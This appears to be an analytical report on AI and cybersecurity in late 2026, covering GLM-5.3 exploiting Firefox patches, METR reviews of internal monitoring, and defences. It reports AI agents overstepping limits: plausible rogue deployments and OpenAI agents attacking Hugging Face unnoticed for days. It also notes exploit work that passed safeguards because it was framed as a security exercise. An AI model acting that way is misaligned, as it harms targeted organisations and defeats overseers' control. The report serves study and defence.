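Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a repair before the update containing it reaches users. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap, and GLM-5.3 exploited it in attacks on six versions of Firefox. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave the model only information that was public when each version came out, between 17 September and 26 October, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. The attacks could steal a file from someone's computer if they merely visited the attacker's web page.

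The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000, but the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000 because the researchers also ran preliminary tests and built a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing would probably pay well over $1,000 for the first attack, but could reuse the set-up for later ones. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, but the researchers had described it to the model as a security exercise.

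GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome browser, although the researchers spent about another $100,000 on the attempt. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release, and the fix should make similar attacks harder. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

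The best closed models could do this earlier. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches and from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code it could not read. Axios reported that the slowest of the Windows attacks took 5.7 hours. That was in June, less than five months before Epoch AI published its results for GLM-5.3.

The speed at which attackers build attacks matters because users install updates gradually. Suppose half of the users who still lack an update install it each week. If attackers need two weeks from the update's release to build an attack, a quarter of users are still exposed when it is ready. If attackers need two days, 82 percent are still exposed. To bring that down to a quarter, half of the remaining users would have to install the update each day.

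Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep repairs private until they are ready to ship, then ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week. Secrecy may help for only a while, because models are getting better at examining the finished program alone to work out what changed, as Mythos did with Windows.

Some attackers already move faster than a weekly update schedule. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes real attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after a flaw was disclosed. For another program, Marimo, the delay was 9 hours and 41 minutes. These times don't show that AI wrote the attacks, but they are already so short that AI could reduce them by less than a day.

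### Monitoring inside AI companies

AI companies are best placed to catch misbehaving agents because they own the computers, can read the agents' reasoning and can stop every copy. Their results therefore suggest how well monitoring can work in favourable conditions.

METR examined whether AI agents used inside four leading AI companies in early 2026 could start a rogue deployment without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models, read their unedited reasoning and see non-public information about how it monitored them. METR then considered means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they did not have the means to make one highly robust against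 the companies' security and monitoring.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. In July, OpenAI took about eight days to notice that hundreds of its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Outside investigators then used about $400,000 of computing credits to work out what had happened. Most of those agents had stopped by then, so the incident is better evidence of slow detection than of agents' ability to resist removal.

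METR stands by its conclusions, but the terms of the study probably made the published findings somewhat more favourable to the companies. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider especially relevant.

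In August, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that claim in October, in a second assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

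Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but let them publish it without redactions. Given these limits, the review's criticism is more convincing than praise would have been.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes both monitoring that examines agents' work afterwards and controls that block actions, such as sandboxes and code reviews. Even with both, a company can overlook a broken safeguard. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous content. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons. The commentary also notes that Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

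If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, it could rise quickly when they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more non-public data than the October review. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. Models that speed up AI research would also make capabilities grow faster.

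METR's reasoning is mildly reassuring about open-weight models. An open-weight model with the abilities of Anthropic's July models would have the same limitations, whether or not anyone monitored it. But METR was judging what models might do on their own, and a criminal who directs a model can make up for some of its weaknesses. The reassurance also lasts only until open-weight models become more capable. Anthropic can monitor a more dangerous model more closely, but nobody can do this for every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Careful operators can keep logs and use sandboxes, but the *AgentWorm* experiment found that few operators switched the sandbox on.

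### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

People outside AI companies have been using agents to attack ordinary organisations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used harnesses that security professionals had built for authorised testing. They combined these with cheap open-weight models or with closed models they accessed through illegal resellers, so keeping weights closed would not have stopped all of the attacks.

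The most prominent harness was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

The NCSC found that attackers exploited familiar kinds of weakness. The agents searched for them faster and more thoroughly than people do, at little cost. Within minutes, they could find a forgotten password or key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen. The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

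Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that software companies were finding many more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. This is consistent with the NCSC's later account if attackers mostly used agents to find old weaknesses and had not yet made much use of the new flaws. In that case, the autumn attacks do not show how well defences would hold against the abilities GLM-5.3 demonstrated on Firefox.

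Figures from Japan suggest a steep increase in breaches. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't separate them from the rest, and one break-in at a supplier can lead to reports from many of its customers.

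On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

A more specific claim is that open-source agents took 2,500 government personnel records. This may refer to an attack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found that the attacker used open-source AI agents. The attack is reasonably well supported, but the number of records is unconfirmed, so it isn't a reliable measure of what agents can steal. "Open-source" may also describe only the agents' harness, which can run on a closed model.

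People directed these attacks, so they are evidence of misuse and provide little evidence about whether agents would start attacks on their own. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The attacks do show that many organisations have weaknesses that an uncontrolled agent could also use.

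### Can well-controlled AI police the rest?

On an optimistic view, AI companies and governments will use their own agents to find and stop the dangerous ones. Defenders get the best models first, and they have more money and computing power than most attackers. A single fix to Firefox can protect about 200 million users. Open-weight models can also help defenders. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, Axios reported.

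Defenders can also search for flaws first. Similar models tend to find the same ones, so a developer who checks new code with a good model before publishing it will remove many of the flaws an attacker's model would have found. If every developer did this, there might eventually be few easy-to-find flaws left.

Earlier hacking tools offer some support for this. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, recalls that tools such as Metasploit caused alarm in the 2000s because they automated parts of hacking. Attackers used them, but serious defenders adopted them too. On this view, the danger is greatest during the transition, before defenders have adapted. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly expects AI to favour attackers in the near term while offering defenders long-term benefits.

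Attackers have an advantage because they need only one way in. Suppose a company has 200 machines that anyone can reach over the internet, and each has a 1 percent chance of lacking an important update. The chance that at least one is vulnerable is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 percent.

The company could bring this down to 18 percent by installing updates reliably enough to cut each machine's chance to 0.1 percent. It could get the same result by leaving only 20 machines open to the internet (1 − 0.99^20), which may be easier. On 1 December, the NCSC recommended both shrinking exposure and installing updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Two AI models had just solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw.

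But getting in is usually only the first step. If an attacker has to take five more steps to reach anything valuable, and defenders have a 30 percent chance of noticing each one, the defenders will notice at least one step in 83 percent of attacks (1 − 0.7^5), assuming the chances are independent. Detection helps only if somebody acts on the alarm. In June, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to their agents' message board but let the test continue.

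Needing only one opening is also less of an advantage to a population of agents that is trying to grow. Repairing half of the vulnerable machines could stop the growth, even if it doesn't protect a particular bank from a thief.

Defenders also need permission to act. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon quotes security researcher Halvar Flake as saying that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker whose agent crashes a hospital's computer can try another hospital, but a defensive agent that disconnects the same computer by mistake may harm a patient. The hospital will therefore want a person to approve such actions, which takes time. Martin reports that Chismon expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because ideas for autonomous defence are not yet mature enough to rely on.

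Defensive agents normally have no right to enter other people's computers. If an agent is hiding on a neglected television box in someone's home, an AI company can't log in and delete it, even with a better model. The company would need help from the owner, the manufacturer or the authorities.

The defensive agents also have to be trustworthy. If they run on the same model as the agents they are meant to catch, some might accept the same excuses for bad behaviour. Similarly, the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

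Well-controlled AI can therefore make uncontrolled agents less common, mainly by finding flaws early and detecting intruders. Hunting down agents wherever they run would require legal powers and a degree of trust in automated decisions that defenders do not yet have.

### Limiting the damage

Some attacks will succeed however good the defences are. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is the ability to limit the damage and recover. For example, a hospital could keep backups that its network can't reach and practise working without computers for a day.

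Suppose a company faces four attacks a year, a quarter of them succeed, and each success costs it $200,000. Its expected loss is $200,000 a year. If agents triple the number of attacks, the expected loss rises to $600,000. Tested backups that cut the cost of each successful attack by two thirds would bring the expected loss back to $200,000, whether a criminal or an uncontrolled agent was responsible. The company can prepare these backups without knowing which model the attackers used or how far open-weight models are behind the frontier.

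Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. This is encouraging about disruptive uses that need an organisation's cooperation, but less so about security, because a small criminal group can adopt a new agent in an afternoon while a hospital is still testing last month's updates. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. This may favour attackers too, because it is easy to verify that a break-in worked, while running a hospital's security involves many judgements that are hard to verify. Both points strengthen their case for reforming institutions before the need becomes urgent.

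Resilience can't undo every kind of harm. A hospital's backup restores deleted patient records but doesn't make stolen ones private again, and it doesn't help against a pathogen. Agents can also get back in if the hospital restores its computers without fixing the flaw that let them in.
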